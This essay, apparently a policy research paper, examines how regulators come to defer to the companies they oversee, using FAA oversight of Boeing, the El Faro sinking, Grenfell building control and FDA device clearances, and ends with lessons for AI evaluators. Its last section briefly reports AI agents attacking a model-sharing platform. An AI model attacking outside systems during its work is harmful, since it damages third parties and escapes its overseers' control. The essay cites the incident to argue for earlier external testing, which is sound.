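MITRE also held 25 focus groups with 93 employees and managers in January 2020. Participants described an unwritten code that favoured a more "liberal-minded" view of risk and solutions that suited both sides. Some managers complained that staff followed the regulations "too much by the book". The two groups evidently disagreed about what standard was reasonable. If the managers' standard had loosened over the years, they might sincerely have regarded their engineers as rigid.

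But participants also said that companies took decisions they disliked to senior FAA leaders or Congress, and that Congress and FAA policy pushed managers to be accommodating. Some thought leaders who had worked in industry trusted it too much. Regulatory capture and orders from Congress could therefore have produced the same attitudes without any gradual change in what managers thought was safe.

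The reasons managers gave in particular disputes help somewhat to distinguish these. In its paper on the rudder cable, the FAA suggested that the MAX's new engine would rarely break apart because the previous 737's engine had an "excellent" record. This statement was not part of the formal finding that the design complied, and the review panel rejected the reasoning because the engines were too different. As with the flight hours cited for MCAS, past success seems to have made a new risk look acceptable. The lightning decision looks more like a response to pressure, since managers reversed the rejection within a week, after Boeing appealed.

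One focus-group participant said, "Our good safety record pushed us to delegate to manufacturers". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that past safety had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent. It pointed to a May 2019 speech in which the acting FAA Administrator stressed that there had been only one fatality in ten years. Both claims closely match the hypothesis of institutional habituation, but the evidence here is weak. The participant was speaking after the crashes, and the acting Administrator was defending the FAA's record and may not have been explaining why it had delegated more in earlier years.

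## How the FAA took authority back from Boeing and returned it, 2019 to 2026

The FAA tightened its control of Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes and loosened it as time passed, which is consistent with accidents making a regulator stricter and quiet years making it laxer. But a regulator with good evidence that Boeing's work had improved would also have loosened control, so the explanation depends on how much the FAA knew about that work each time it moved to return authority.

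Boeing's ODA unit can make findings on designs and issue airworthiness certificates for finished aircraft. After the crashes, the FAA took back the power to issue certificates, although the fault lay in the design. MCAS worked as the approved design specified, so the aircraft would have passed even a perfect final inspection. Boeing kept its ODA throughout and could still make findings on designs, under tighter rules.

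| Date | Event | Power affected |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | The FAA takes over all airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX | Finished aircraft |
| December 2020 | Congress limits what the FAA may delegate when it approves designs | Designs |
| February 2022 | The FAA takes over all airworthiness certificates for the 787 | Finished aircraft |
| May 2022 | The FAA extends Boeing's ODA for three years instead of the usual five | Both |
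| January 2024 | A door plug blows out of a new 737 MAX 9, and the FAA caps MAX production | Rate of production |
| June 2025 | A renewed ODA takes effect, again for three years | Both |
| September 2025 | Boeing's unit and the FAA start issuing certificates in alternate weeks | Finished aircraft |
| May 2026 | The FAA approves production of 47 MAX aircraft a month, having already eased the original cap of 38 | Rate of production |
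| July 2026 | Boeing's unit resumes issuing all 737 MAX and 787 certificates | Finished aircraft |

### Tighter rules for designs

Congress told the FAA to delegate more in 2012 and 2018, then changed direction with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The act's main limit on delegation, as Senator Maria Cantwell summarised it in a letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025), is that the FAA must review and verify all assumptions about how people will behave before it delegates work on a safety-critical design feature to Boeing's unit.

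This rule would have required the FAA to check Boeing's assumption about how quickly pilots would react to MCAS, and the agency's own simulator test might have reproduced the 10-second result. The rule would help less if FAA staff used data selected by the company to verify its assumptions.

The Act also required the FAA to eliminate or minimise companies' interference with their unit members, and it created the expert panel that later examined Boeing's safety culture. The FAA issued its notice on interference in September 2022, about twenty months after the Act passed.

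In May 2022 Ian Won, who managed the FAA office overseeing Boeing, extended the company's ODA for only three years. Won wrote that the FAA would review interference, the ODA unit's independence, its self-audits and how promptly Boeing corrected faults, and would expect proof of "effective implementation" before the next renewal. A short extension is a sensible guard against drift because officials must review the ODA again while they still remember their concerns.

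The FAA renewed the ODA for three years from 1 June 2025. According to Gill (2025), in *Boeing Gets 3-Year Extension From FAA To Perform Specific Safety Checks In-House*, the agency said it had assessed Boeing's safeguards against interference and the unit's ability to audit itself. Both had been on Won's list. The renewal was again for less than five years, which suggests that the FAA was not simply going back to normal.

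In October 2026 the FAA certified the design of the 737-10, the largest MAX, after nearly 1,000 test flights (Boeing, 2026). The number of flights is a poor measure of scrutiny, and a more useful one would be the share of certification plans that the FAA kept for its own staff. On the MAX 8, that share had fallen to 13 per cent by late 2016.

### The request of August 2023

In August 2023, less than four years after the FAA took over issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX, agency officials first asked their superiors to let Boeing's unit issue certificates again for both the 737 and the 787. FAA staff had by then done more than 900 airworthiness inspections, and the official who drafted the request reported that the quality of Boeing's aircraft had steadily improved.

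That official's own data suggested otherwise, according to the Transportation Department inspector general's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024). The auditors fitted a trend line to the monthly averages for the 737 and found that issues per inspection had risen by 0.091 a month, or nearly three per aircraft between December 2020 and July 2023. They counted only three inspections for the 787, too few to show a trend.

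The rising count doesn't suggest that inspectors had become habituated to the work. They may have found more problems because hundreds of similar inspections had made them more thorough, which is the opposite of habituation. Boeing's aircraft may also have been getting worse, in which case the official was wrong about the company.

Officials who oversaw those inspections pushed for delegation, perhaps because they wanted the inspectors' time for other work. They may also have taken the absence of another disaster as a sign of improvement, which would be institutional habituation. The mismatch between the official's impression and the data is some evidence of habituation, but the auditors did not establish what the official was thinking.

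### The door plug

Senior FAA officials had not yet approved the request when, on 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of Alaska Airlines flight 1282 shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Boeing had delivered the aircraft, a 737 MAX 9, about two months earlier. Workers at Boeing's Renton factory had opened the plug to replace damaged rivets nearby. A photograph taken after the repair shows the plug closed, with bolts missing from the three visible locations.

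FAA employees must have certified that aircraft themselves, because they had issued every 737 MAX airworthiness certificate since November 2019, so the accident is no evidence that Boeing's unit was a worse final inspector than the FAA. The cabin lining had probably covered the door plug by the time of the final inspection. The accident is good evidence that such an inspection can miss a dangerous fault whoever does it.

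The FAA responded by launching a special audit and imposing a production cap, which *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026) called unprecedented. At a U.S. Senate hearing, a senator cited news reports that the FAA had found 97 instances of products not meeting its standards at Boeing and 21 at its fuselage supplier, Spirit AeroSystems. The agency planned to add 55 inspectors at the two companies by the end of 2024, according to *FAA's failing system of monitoring Boeing blasted by federal watchdog* (Anchorage Daily News, 2024).

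A regulator that deferred out of habit would also react to such a shock, but the extra scrutiny concentrated on Boeing and its main supplier, as we would expect if the FAA's deference depended on trust that each company had earned.

### Many audits, little follow-up

In fiscal years 2021 to 2023, before the accident, FAA inspectors completed more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers, when the rules required 54. But the DOT OIG found that inspectors largely chose for themselves what to examine, and a senior FAA official said they tended to choose work they already knew. Inspectors seldom visited outside the first shift on weekdays. The FAA's audit database recorded a manufacturing process only if an inspector had found something wrong with it, so the agency couldn't tell which of the more than 6,800 final assembly processes for the 737 and 787 its inspectors had never examined.

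Inspectors also treated nearly every fault as isolated. At the 737 factory they recorded 107 violations in inspection and testing over those three years and classed only 3 as systemic. Boeing could correct a fault classed as isolated without finding its root cause. In one case an inspector classed faulty work instructions as isolated, although Boeing used them on every aircraft.

At least three times, the FAA accepted "institutionalized inertia" as the explanation for repeated faults at a supplier, then approved changes to inspections that did not address the inertia. The FAA had never delegated this work, but its inspectors still deferred by accepting the company's explanation for faults they had found themselves. Vague definitions and a poor database could explain most of this without habituation, although judging each fault separately could also allow normalization of deviance.

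Complaints about pressure took even longer to handle. Boeing had reported 34 allegations of undue pressure on people who worked for the FAA inside the company. The FAA had closed 14 of them after an average of 335 days, and the other 20 had been under review for an average of more than 454 days. Boeing often left out details the FAA needed to judge the company's investigations, and the FAA did not enforce its requirement to provide them.

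The managers who wanted to return the certificates did not know about these FAA investigations, even though the agency had put the groups overseeing Boeing under one reporting structure in March 2023. FAA managers did recognize the danger. They told the auditors that unit members were most likely to feel pressure at the final inspection, because the certificate is the last thing Boeing needs to deliver an aircraft.

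### Did the FAA have criteria?

The auditors asked the FAA what Boeing had to achieve to regain authority. The FAA said that criteria existed but could not produce them. It instead referred the auditors to Boeing's own approach for showing that its production was stable. The inspector general recommended "specific and measurable criteria", which the FAA agreed to set by 30 September 2025.

In April 2025, Cantwell asked the FAA to explain any criteria it had already established. On 26 September, the FAA (2025) announced that Boeing's unit would issue certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft starting on 29 September, the day before the criteria were due. The FAA cited a thorough review of production quality but did not state a threshold that Boeing had met.

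In July 2026, the FAA returned the rest of the authority, again without stating any criteria, and the public still doesn't know whether they existed by then. The FAA may well have set some internally, and these could have constrained its own managers. But outsiders can't check whether the agency chose the standard before or after it saw Boeing's results.

The FAA at least did not return the authority automatically. Early in 2026, its Administrator, Bryan Bedford, told a conference in Singapore that Boeing was making progress but still "needs to do more", according to Airways.

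### The alternating weeks

From 29 September 2025, Boeing's unit and the FAA issued certificates in alternating weeks. The following July, the FAA (2026) reported "comparable production quality findings" over eight months, regardless of who issued the certificates. The FAA did not define "comparable" in its decision or publish with it the number of aircraft in each group or the number and seriousness of the findings.

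A strength of this method is that the FAA can compare Boeing's inspections with its own. Aircraft that leave the same line in neighbouring weeks should be about equally good, so if Boeing's unit inspects them less carefully, it should find fewer faults. The FAA could not make this comparison in 2023 because it had only its own inspectors' findings.

Whether the FAA could have noticed a difference depends on its size, the number of aircraft compared and how much the issue counts varied. Suppose the FAA and Boeing's unit each inspected 150 aircraft, and FAA staff found an average of five issues per aircraft, with a standard deviation of five for both groups. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the true gap would have to be about 2.8 × 5 × √(2/150) ≈ 1.6 issues per aircraft, or roughly a third of the FAA's average. If Boeing's unit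 found a fifth fewer issues than the FAA, the FAA would miss the difference more often than not.

Serious faults are rare, which makes it much harder to compare how well the FAA and Boeing's unit catch them. Suppose one aircraft in 100 has a serious fault, and FAA staff would catch 80 per cent of these faults but Boeing's unit only 40 per cent. If each inspected 150 aircraft, the FAA would find an average of 1.2 serious faults and Boeing's unit 0.6. But about half the time, Boeing's unit would find at least as many as the FAA.

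Boeing also knew each week whether the FAA or its own unit was inspecting. If it had held aircraft with more faults for its own weeks, its unit could have matched the FAA's count of faults with less scrutiny. There is no evidence that Boeing did this, but assigning individual aircraft at random, without telling the factory in advance, would have ruled it out. The unit members also knew that Boeing's full authority depended on their performance, so they had good reason to be careful during the trial. The FAA now needs to know whether they are as careful outside a trial.

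Even if the FAA and Boeing agreed perfectly, both could still miss the same faults. FAA staff had certified the aircraft with the missing bolts, and an equally good Boeing unit would presumably have certified it too.

In a better test, both teams would independently inspect some of the same aircraft. If FAA staff found 8 faults and Boeing's unit found 6, with 4 in common, then FAA staff caught 4 of the unit's 6, or two-thirds. If they also caught two-thirds of all the faults, their 8 would imply a total of about 12, of which the two teams together found 10 and missed about 2. This estimate would be too low if some faults are hard for everyone to see, such as those in bolts behind a panel, but the FAA would still learn more from it than from comparing two averages.

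None of this bears on design review, because neither team has to decide whether the approved design is safe.

### Where inspectors are most useful

The FAA's main argument for returning the certificates is that its inspectors can do more good earlier in production. They can watch critical stages of assembly, look for trends, and check that mechanics follow the approved design. Bedford said they would spend more of their time "identifying and addressing potential risks earlier in the manufacturing process".

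The door-plug accident supports this argument. An inspector present when workers closed the plug could have seen that the bolts were missing, but one who signed the certificate weeks later probably could not have.

Critics have focused on how readily the FAA trusts Boeing. Cantwell called the 2023 request especially troubling because officials made it the same month the fuselage with the damaged rivets left the supplier for Renton. In *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*, Senator Tammy Duckworth accused the agency of trying to recreate the permissive policies that preceded the crashes.

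The pressure on unit members seems a stronger argument against the return. While the FAA issued the certificates, it made Boeing schedule inspections, so the company could no longer present an aircraft without notice and expect a quick signature. The FAA did not say in its July 2026 announcement whether Boeing's unit would keep that protection. Supporters of the return inside the agency fairly replied in 2024 that nobody could judge Boeing's safeguards against pressure until its unit resumed final inspections. The alternating weeks gave the FAA a chance to test those safeguards, but a count of production faults is a poor measure of pressure.

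I think the FAA is right about where faults are easiest to see. But moving inspectors earlier in production will help only if they are better at choosing what to examine than they were before 2024. The FAA told the inspector general that it would have a structured plan for auditing Boeing by March 2026, and that by September 2027 it would assess and improve the database, which fails to show what inspectors have covered. It gave Boeing back the authority to issue certificates between those dates.

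The FAA could also have kept a small random share of the final inspections. One in ten would be about five 737s a month at the new production limit. That would leave most inspectors free for the factory floor and let the agency keep comparing its inspections with those of Boeing's unit.

### Fading alarm or new evidence?

About 53 months passed between the second MAX crash and the 2023 request. After the door-plug accident, the FAA let Boeing issue some of the certificates again within 21 months and all of them within 31. These intervals are consistent with habituation, in which later shocks have less effect. But the door-plug accident was far less deadly than the crashes, so a shorter response was reasonable even without habituation.

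The two attempts to return authority also rested on different evidence. In 2023 officials said quality was improving, but the FAA's own inspection data conflicted with that. In 2026 the FAA had at least run a trial, although it published too little for outsiders to judge the result. The first attempt looks like the FAA becoming deferential again as alarm faded, while the second could be that or a reasonable response to better work.

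The FAA has also relaxed Boeing's production limit, raising it in steps from 38 aircraft a month to 47 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). Moving from the old limit to the new one would give the FAA 24 per cent more aircraft to oversee, but Boeing was still working its way up from 42 a month in November 2026. It blamed delays in its wing shop and said it would not rush (Focal News, 2026, *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*).

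The FAA has continued to act against Boeing. *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the company had paid a penalty for 737 production and safety violations. In November the agency ordered inspections of 787s because records of production checks were missing, which raised concerns that lightning could ignite a fuel tank (*FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records*, Ryan, 2026). The underlying faults may be older than the July decision, so these cases provide little evidence about the certificates Boeing's unit has issued since.

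The FAA also still controls Boeing's expansion. It has added the 737 to the production certificate for Boeing's factory in Everett, Washington, but Boeing must complete an FAA audit before it can deliver aircraft from the new line there (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

In November 2026 the inspector general opened another audit of how the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers. The German trade article *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen* reports that the audit will cover the FAA's recently revised method of assessing manufacturers' risk. The FAA has promised to cooperate.

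## Ships, buildings and medical devices

The FAA delegated much of the checking of the 737 MAX to Boeing and approved the aircraft as an amendment to a 1967 design. A regulator can do either of these without the other. Private bodies inspect many American ships and English buildings, so those cases are mainly about delegation. The FDA clears most medical devices itself, by comparing each one with an earlier device. If deference comes only from delegation, there should be none in the FDA's reviews of these devices.

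### The El Faro

On 1 October 2015 the American cargo ship El Faro sank near the Bahamas during Hurricane Joaquin, and all 33 people aboard died. The Coast Guard had delegated many of the ship's safety inspections to the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS). ABS is a classification society, a private body that writes technical standards for ships and charges their owners to survey them.

The Coast Guard delegates these inspections under its Alternate Compliance Program, which began in the mid-1990s. MarineLink traces the program to shipowners' complaints that duplicate inspections by the Coast Guard and the classification societies were delaying their ships. A society's surveyors now do specified inspections, while the Coast Guard still issues the ship's certificate. The El Faro joined the program in 2006, according to slides from the NTSB (2017).

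The owners had a point about duplication, but a second inspection can catch what the first one missed. Unless the remaining inspector improves, dropping the second inspection lowers scrutiny even if nobody becomes less careful.

In the U.S. Coast Guard's *Steam Ship El Faro (O.N. 561732) Sinking and Loss of the Vessel* (2017), the Commandant, who heads the service, blamed the loss mainly on the captain's decision to sail close to a Category 3 hurricane. The Commandant also criticised the operating company, which had deliberately stopped helping its captains plan for heavy weather. Better inspections therefore might not have saved the ship.

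The inspection problems went beyond this voyage. ABS served 92 per cent of the US deep-draft fleet, and the Commandant wrote that it had failed on multiple occasions to find or resolve long-standing faults. The Coast Guard had failed to oversee ABS in this case and "has not sustained the proficiency and policy framework to do so in general". According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Steam Ship El Faro*, the Marine Board that investigated the sinking had similar concerns about the El Faro's sister ship and several other vessels, so it widened its inquiry to the entire programme. It found a pattern of deficiencies in some of the programme's ships and called for "seminal change", The Maritime Executive reported.

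An agency seldom volunteers that it has lost the ability to do part of its job, so the Commandant's statement is good evidence that oversight had declined. It doesn't show when the decline began or how large it was.

Lack of practice probably explains some of it. The El Faro was a steamship, and the Marine Board recommended a course on inspecting steam plants. The U.S. Coast Guard had only recently created one, and it also agreed to train its senior inspectors in auditing classification societies. Inspectors who delegate most inspections get fewer chances to learn what a badly maintained ship looks like, so they have more trouble judging the surveyors' work. Downer argued that the FAA never had enough practical knowledge to judge a new airliner, whereas the Coast Guard seems to have had the knowledge it needed and let some of it lapse.

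This kind of capacity gap can make delegation hard to reverse. The Commandant wrote that programmes like this one had changed "from an option to a necessity" for both the Coast Guard and the industry.

### Thirty-two years after the Marine Electric

After the cargo ship Marine Electric capsized and sank in 1983, a Marine Board criticised the quality of the ship's surveys and the Coast Guard's system of delegating them. The Commandant at the time disagreed, arguing that poor surveys of one ship could not justify condemning the entire system. Investigators of the El Faro sinking found similar issues 32 years later, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases its Final Report on the El Faro Tragedy*.

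Shipowners' complaints and a growing workload are better documented as reasons for the Coast Guard's new programme than any loss of attention. The programme did start about twelve years after the Marine Electric sank, which looks like the result of fading alarm. But the earlier Commandant defended delegation while responding to the accident, when the agency should have been at its strictest if fading alarm were the explanation.

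The El Faro's history also resembles the 737's. An American ship that undergoes a major conversion has to meet current safety standards, much as a sufficiently changed aircraft needs a new type certificate. The El Faro's owner added a 90-foot section to the hull in 1993, which counted as a major conversion. In 2005 and 2006 the ship was modified to carry 1,414 containers and allowed to float more than two feet deeper in the water. The NTSB found that, after the company asked for reconsideration, the Coast Guard decided these changes were not a major conversion.

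The El Faro was held to older standards, and its crew had no damage control plan on the night it sank. Cargo ships built after 1992 must carry one. The Maritime Executive notes that such a plan could have included an instruction to close the ventilation dampers if the ship leaned heavily to one side. It is uncertain whether a different ruling in 2006 would have put a plan on board. The Marine Board recommended a review of how the Coast Guard makes such rulings, including its use of precedent, and the Commandant agreed.

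The Marine Board also wanted Coast Guard inspectors to attend more of the societies' audits. The Commandant agreed that more oversight was needed but chose to target it using risk and data, calling a general increase in frequency arbitrary. This targeting has the same weakness as the FAA's risk models, because a ship whose faults the surveyors miss will look safe and get less attention. The planned audits of how surveyors carry out individual delegated tasks should help, since they don't rely entirely on the surveyors' own results.

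### Grenfell and the choice of inspector

In June 2017 a fire in Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. It spread through combustible cladding that contractors had fitted during a recent refurbishment. In its final report in 2024, the public inquiry criticised the entire system of building control, under which inspectors check plans and building work against national regulations.

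Local councils once did all of this checking. The Building Act 1984 let private approved inspectors compete with them, although only the councils could take enforcement action. Only one private body competed with them until 1997, when the market opened to others. The Building Control Independent Panel (2026), which the government set up in response to the inquiry, reports that many builders then moved to private inspectors for speed and commercial flexibility. In 2012 and 2013 the government also removed several points at which builders had to notify the council so that it could inspect.

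According to the inquiry, inspectors had come to see themselves as advisers who helped applicants get approval. It attributed this partly to commercial interests, because private inspectors wanted to keep their customers and councils wanted to win them back. The Building Control Independent Panel (2025) wrote that developers often chose the lowest quote that offered the quickest route to approval.

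Grenfell Tower is a poor example of delegation, because the local council's own building control department checked the refurbishment. The surveyor who approved it, John Hoban, told the inquiry that he had been handling up to 130 projects at once. Inside Housing reported that his team had shrunk from 12 people to four or five. According to the Fire Protection Association, his manager replied that many of those projects had not started or were inactive, and only around 30 were current.

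The inquiry agreed that the council had a serious capacity problem but did not accept it as an excuse. Councils already had the power to demand tests of the cladding, and some did not ask hard questions. A surveyor with 30 active projects might well have had time to ask for a test certificate, so understaffing explains missed inspections better than it explains a habit of accepting manufacturers' claims.

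Competition also predicts a different pattern from habituation. If inspectors are lenient to keep a client, they have a reason to be lenient on the first job, and so does a new inspector from the same firm. Boeing cannot take an application to a rival of the FAA, so this pressure was absent from the MAX's certification. The closer parallel is the auditors in Gujarat whom the polluting plants chose and paid.

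There is some evidence of a decline over time. The panel heard that inspectors sometimes visited standard house types only when the building was complete, and so missed structural defects. It attributed low inspection levels to pressure from clients and the looser rules after 2013, not to habituation, although building the same house hundreds of times creates ideal conditions for it. The panel relied on meetings, visits and a call for evidence, which can identify a problem but not measure how fast it grew.

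Scotland could help test whether competition between inspectors explains the failure to stop combustible cladding, because it never had this mixture of public and private inspectors. The Scottish Government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry recommendations* (2026) therefore describes the issues before the English panel as irrelevant to Scotland. But the Building Control Independent Panel noted that combustible cladding was in use across the United Kingdom. If it was about as common on Scottish towers as on English ones, competition would be a weak explanation.

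### The cost of taking work back

The Building Safety Act 2022 removed the choice of inspector for high-rise residential buildings. A new Building Safety Regulator now approves the design before construction starts (gateway 2) and the finished building before anyone moves in (gateway 3).

The new system soon had a large backlog. According to Housing Today (2026), the median approval for a new building in August 2025 took 43 weeks (the law allows 12), and the BSR approved only 39 per cent of applications. That month the BSR started replacing its original system of review teams with a new unit, which handled applications for new buildings faster.

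The table compares gateway 2 decisions from April to June 2026 (Building Safety Regulator, 2026) with those from the 12 weeks to 1 November (Building Safety Regulator, *Building control approval application data*, 2026).

| Type of work | Approved, April to June | Approved, 12 weeks to 1 November | Median time, April to June | Median time, 12 weeks to 1 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New buildings and conversions | 89% | 95% | 22 weeks | 20 weeks |
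| Repairs to the outside, such as replacing cladding | 85% | 93% | 35 weeks | 32 weeks |
| Internal refurbishment | 73% | 91% | 28 weeks | 30 weeks |

Delays can be dangerous as well as expensive. In November 2026, 23,479 homes were in blocks whose external repairs were still going through the approval process, and many of those repairs are meant to remove a fire risk. Kennedys' *Gateway 3 delays leave thousands of new homes empty* reported that nearly 5,600 homes were empty while developers waited for a gateway 3 decision. The legal limit at that stage is normally eight weeks, but the median approval in the latest figures took 21 weeks.

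Some of this disruption comes from starting a regulator almost from nothing, and the median for new buildings has fallen by more than half in little over a year. A regulator that took back work while it still had experienced staff would probably cause less disruption. The BSR also has to oversee the building control bodies that check everything else, and the Building Control Independent Panel heard that the BSR's high-rise work was putting increasing pressure on that role. Taking back the riskiest decisions can therefore leave a regulator less time to supervise those that others still make.

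### What a 95 per cent approval rate means

The Building Safety Regulator's new unit approved 19 of the 31 applications it decided in the first quarter of 2026, or 61 per cent (Building Safety Regulator, 2026). By the autumn, the regulator was approving 40 of 42 applications for new buildings and conversions. The change is too large to be luck. Developers may be submitting better applications now that they know what the regulator wants, or reviewers may have become more lenient under pressure to get homes built, but the approval rate can't show which.

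The rate also excludes applications that the regulator ruled invalid or that developers withdrew. Between April and June the regulator decided 237 applications for internal refurbishments and approved about 173, or 73 per cent. Another 299 applications were invalid or withdrawn, and counting them would lower the approval rate to 32 per cent. That figure would be too low, since a developer can correct a missing document and apply again, but it shows how much the rate depends on whether weak applications are refused or drop out before a decision.

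Habituation seems an unlikely explanation for the rise in the BSR's approval rate. The BSR has existed for only a few years, and the rate rose while it was under heavy criticism for being slow. Political pressure or real improvement could much more easily explain such a quick change.

Gateway 3, like the NRC's second licensing stage, should provide better evidence, because any design fault its inspectors find in the approved plans is one that gateway 2 missed. As of November 2026, no new building that passed gateway 2 had reached a final assessment.

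A surge of applications may show sooner whether a shortage of staff lowers scrutiny. Developers submitted 64 applications for high-rise buildings in September 2026, just before a new levy took effect, compared with 17 in July and 6 in October. If the shortage does lower scrutiny, the September applications should contain more missed faults than the others, or at least take longer to review. Rechecking a random sample from each month would show whether more faults were missed in September.

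The panel wants to extend the ban on customers choosing their own inspector to all buildings. It recommends that a smaller number of public bodies take over the councils' regulatory duties and eventually assign an inspector to each project according to risk, competence and capacity. Inspections could still be delegated to private firms, but customers would not choose the firm, which is close to what the researchers did in Gujarat. In the UK government's *Building Control Independent Panel report* (2026), ministers accepted the panel's overall diagnosis but promised only further analysis of its recommendations.

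### Medical devices and their ancestors

The FDA clears most medical devices through a route called 510(k). The manufacturer names an earlier device, the predicate, and shows that the new one is "substantially equivalent" to it. The new device can then serve as the predicate for the next. When Congress brought devices under this system in 1976, devices already on sale could stay on the market, so many chains of predicates begin with a device that the FDA had never tested for safety.

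In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced one such chain for DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup. They found 95 different devices in its ancestry. DePuy recalled the implant in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation.

Ardaugh and colleagues pointed out that some of those ancestors had already gone out of use because of poor results in patients. An old FDA clearance could therefore still help a descendant reach the market after doctors had learned to avoid the original device. Trust is earned only if somebody checks how the earlier devices performed, but the 510(k) process can pass on an approval without that evidence.

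Small differences can also accumulate. Suppose reviewers have a 97 per cent chance of being right each time they judge a new device to be as safe as the previous one in a chain. After 20 comparisons, the chance that they were right every time is 0.97^20, or about 54 per cent. Even if every reviewer is equally careful, the twentieth may approve a device that nobody would have accepted as equivalent to the original.

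This resembles the normalization of deviance at NASA, except that Congress wrote the practice into law. Rotating the FDA's reviewers would therefore do little to change it.

The obvious defence of 510(k) is that most new devices are modest changes to ones that work, and a full trial of every new syringe would waste money and delay improvements. This defence is harder to apply to implants, because removing a bad one takes surgery. Redberg wanted risky devices to go through both premarket approval, the FDA's stricter route, and randomised trials. Redberg told UCSF (2013) that premarket approval does not always involve such a trial.

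A 2023 JAMA study by Kadakia and colleagues examined how often bad predicates lead to bad devices, which one hip implant can't show. It used Class I recalls, the FDA's category for faults that could seriously injure or kill someone. Among 510(k) devices with such a recall between 2017 and 2021, about 44 per cent had a predicate with a Class I recall too. Devices with such a predicate had roughly six times the risk of a Class I recall. In the same issue, Everhart and colleagues also linked recalled predicates to later recalls.

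Part of this association probably reflects the type of product. Infusion pumps are more likely to fail dangerously than bandages, and the predicate for a new pump will usually be an old pump. But even if the predicate's fault did not cause the new device's, its recall was a warning sign, and the FDA could examine such applications more closely without abolishing the route.

### Chains that end in software

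The FDA's public list of devices that use artificial intelligence had passed 1,200 by mid-2025, and nearly all of them had also come through 510(k). In a 2023 paper in The Lancet Digital Health, Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger examined the predicates of AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of the devices had an immediate predicate without AI.

They also found that the software's task often changed along the chain, especially in radiology. A chain might start with software that displays a scan, then move to software that measures something in it, and end with software that flags a possible disease. Each step can look modest, but the later failures can be harder to notice. A doctor can see when an image fails to load but may not notice when the software overlooks a tumour. MCAS, which looked like an extension of the speed trim system, raised a similar problem.

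Muehlematter and colleagues found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself. This is somewhat reassuring, but less so than it would be for hip implants, because harm from the software is harder to trace. A patient with a failing implant is in pain and sees a surgeon, whereas a patient whose cancer the software missed may never learn that the software had a role. Many clearances and few recalls are therefore weak evidence of careful review.

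### Successes leave no report

The Marine Board and the Grenfell Inquiry produced detailed evidence about how oversight failed, but their cases can't show how often delegation fails, because governments usually hold public inquiries only after a disaster.

In a hypothetical group of 100 agencies that delegate inspections, 40 are lax and 60 are careful. Over some period, each lax agency has a 10 per cent chance of a disaster and each careful one has a 5 per cent chance, so on average there are four disasters at lax agencies and three at careful ones. Investigators who studied all seven would find laxity in 57 per cent of them. They could learn little from this without knowing how common laxity is among agencies that had no disaster. If 57 per cent of all agencies were lax, the same finding would mean that laxity made no difference.

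Hindsight adds to the problem because investigators who know the outcome may conclude that the three careful agencies were lax too. But selection can also make delegation look safer than it is. In the example, 36 of the 40 lax agencies have no disaster, so nobody investigates them, and they may take their clean records as proof that their inspectors do good work.

The recall studies largely avoid this difficulty because they include devices that were never recalled. The Marine Board partly avoided it by looking at other ships, although it widened its inquiry because it already had concerns about some of them.

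Delegation may have worked well for decades in many places. Classification societies survey a large share of the world's merchant ships, and the FAA has used private designees since before the jet age. However, no investigation as thorough as these inquiries seems to have examined a successful long-running delegation programme.

After the El Faro sank, the Coast Guard agreed to publish a yearly report on the share of American ships that it had to stop from sailing, and to link those cases to the classification society whose surveyors had missed or misclassified the faults. These figures include ships that never sink, and they would be most useful if the Coast Guard chose some of the ships to inspect at random, because otherwise a society whose ships it rarely boards will have a good record by default.

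## What the evidence predicts for AI regulators

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a company to get a regulator's approval before it releases a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models). The people who check these models therefore have less power than an FAA engineer or an English building inspector, and many work for private organisations invited by the companies. But they review the same few companies repeatedly, so the findings about inspectors, auditors and certification staff give some idea of how scrutiny of AI models might change.

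### What governments check

The EU's AI Act requires checks before sale for AI systems with high-risk uses, such as hiring or credit scoring. In most cases the company assesses its own system and declares that it complies. An accredited outside body must assess some biometric systems, and AI in products that already needed outside assessment, such as many medical devices. None of these duties applies yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

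Frontier models come under a different part of the Act. Developers of the riskiest ones must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but they can do the evaluations themselves. The European AI Office can demand documents, test a model and ultimately require the company to withdraw it, though the company can release the model without waiting for the office's approval.

The US federal government relies on voluntary testing by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Companies have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). California's 2025 frontier AI law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. New York has passed a similar law, but neither state approves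 models.

These governments have not delegated approval, because they had no power of approval to delegate. But their officials can still defer to a company by reading its safety framework and accepting the conclusions without testing them, just as an FAA engineer could.

### Assessors inside the companies

Outside testing of frontier models is a few years old. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. But most outside tests took place shortly before release, which can be too late. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

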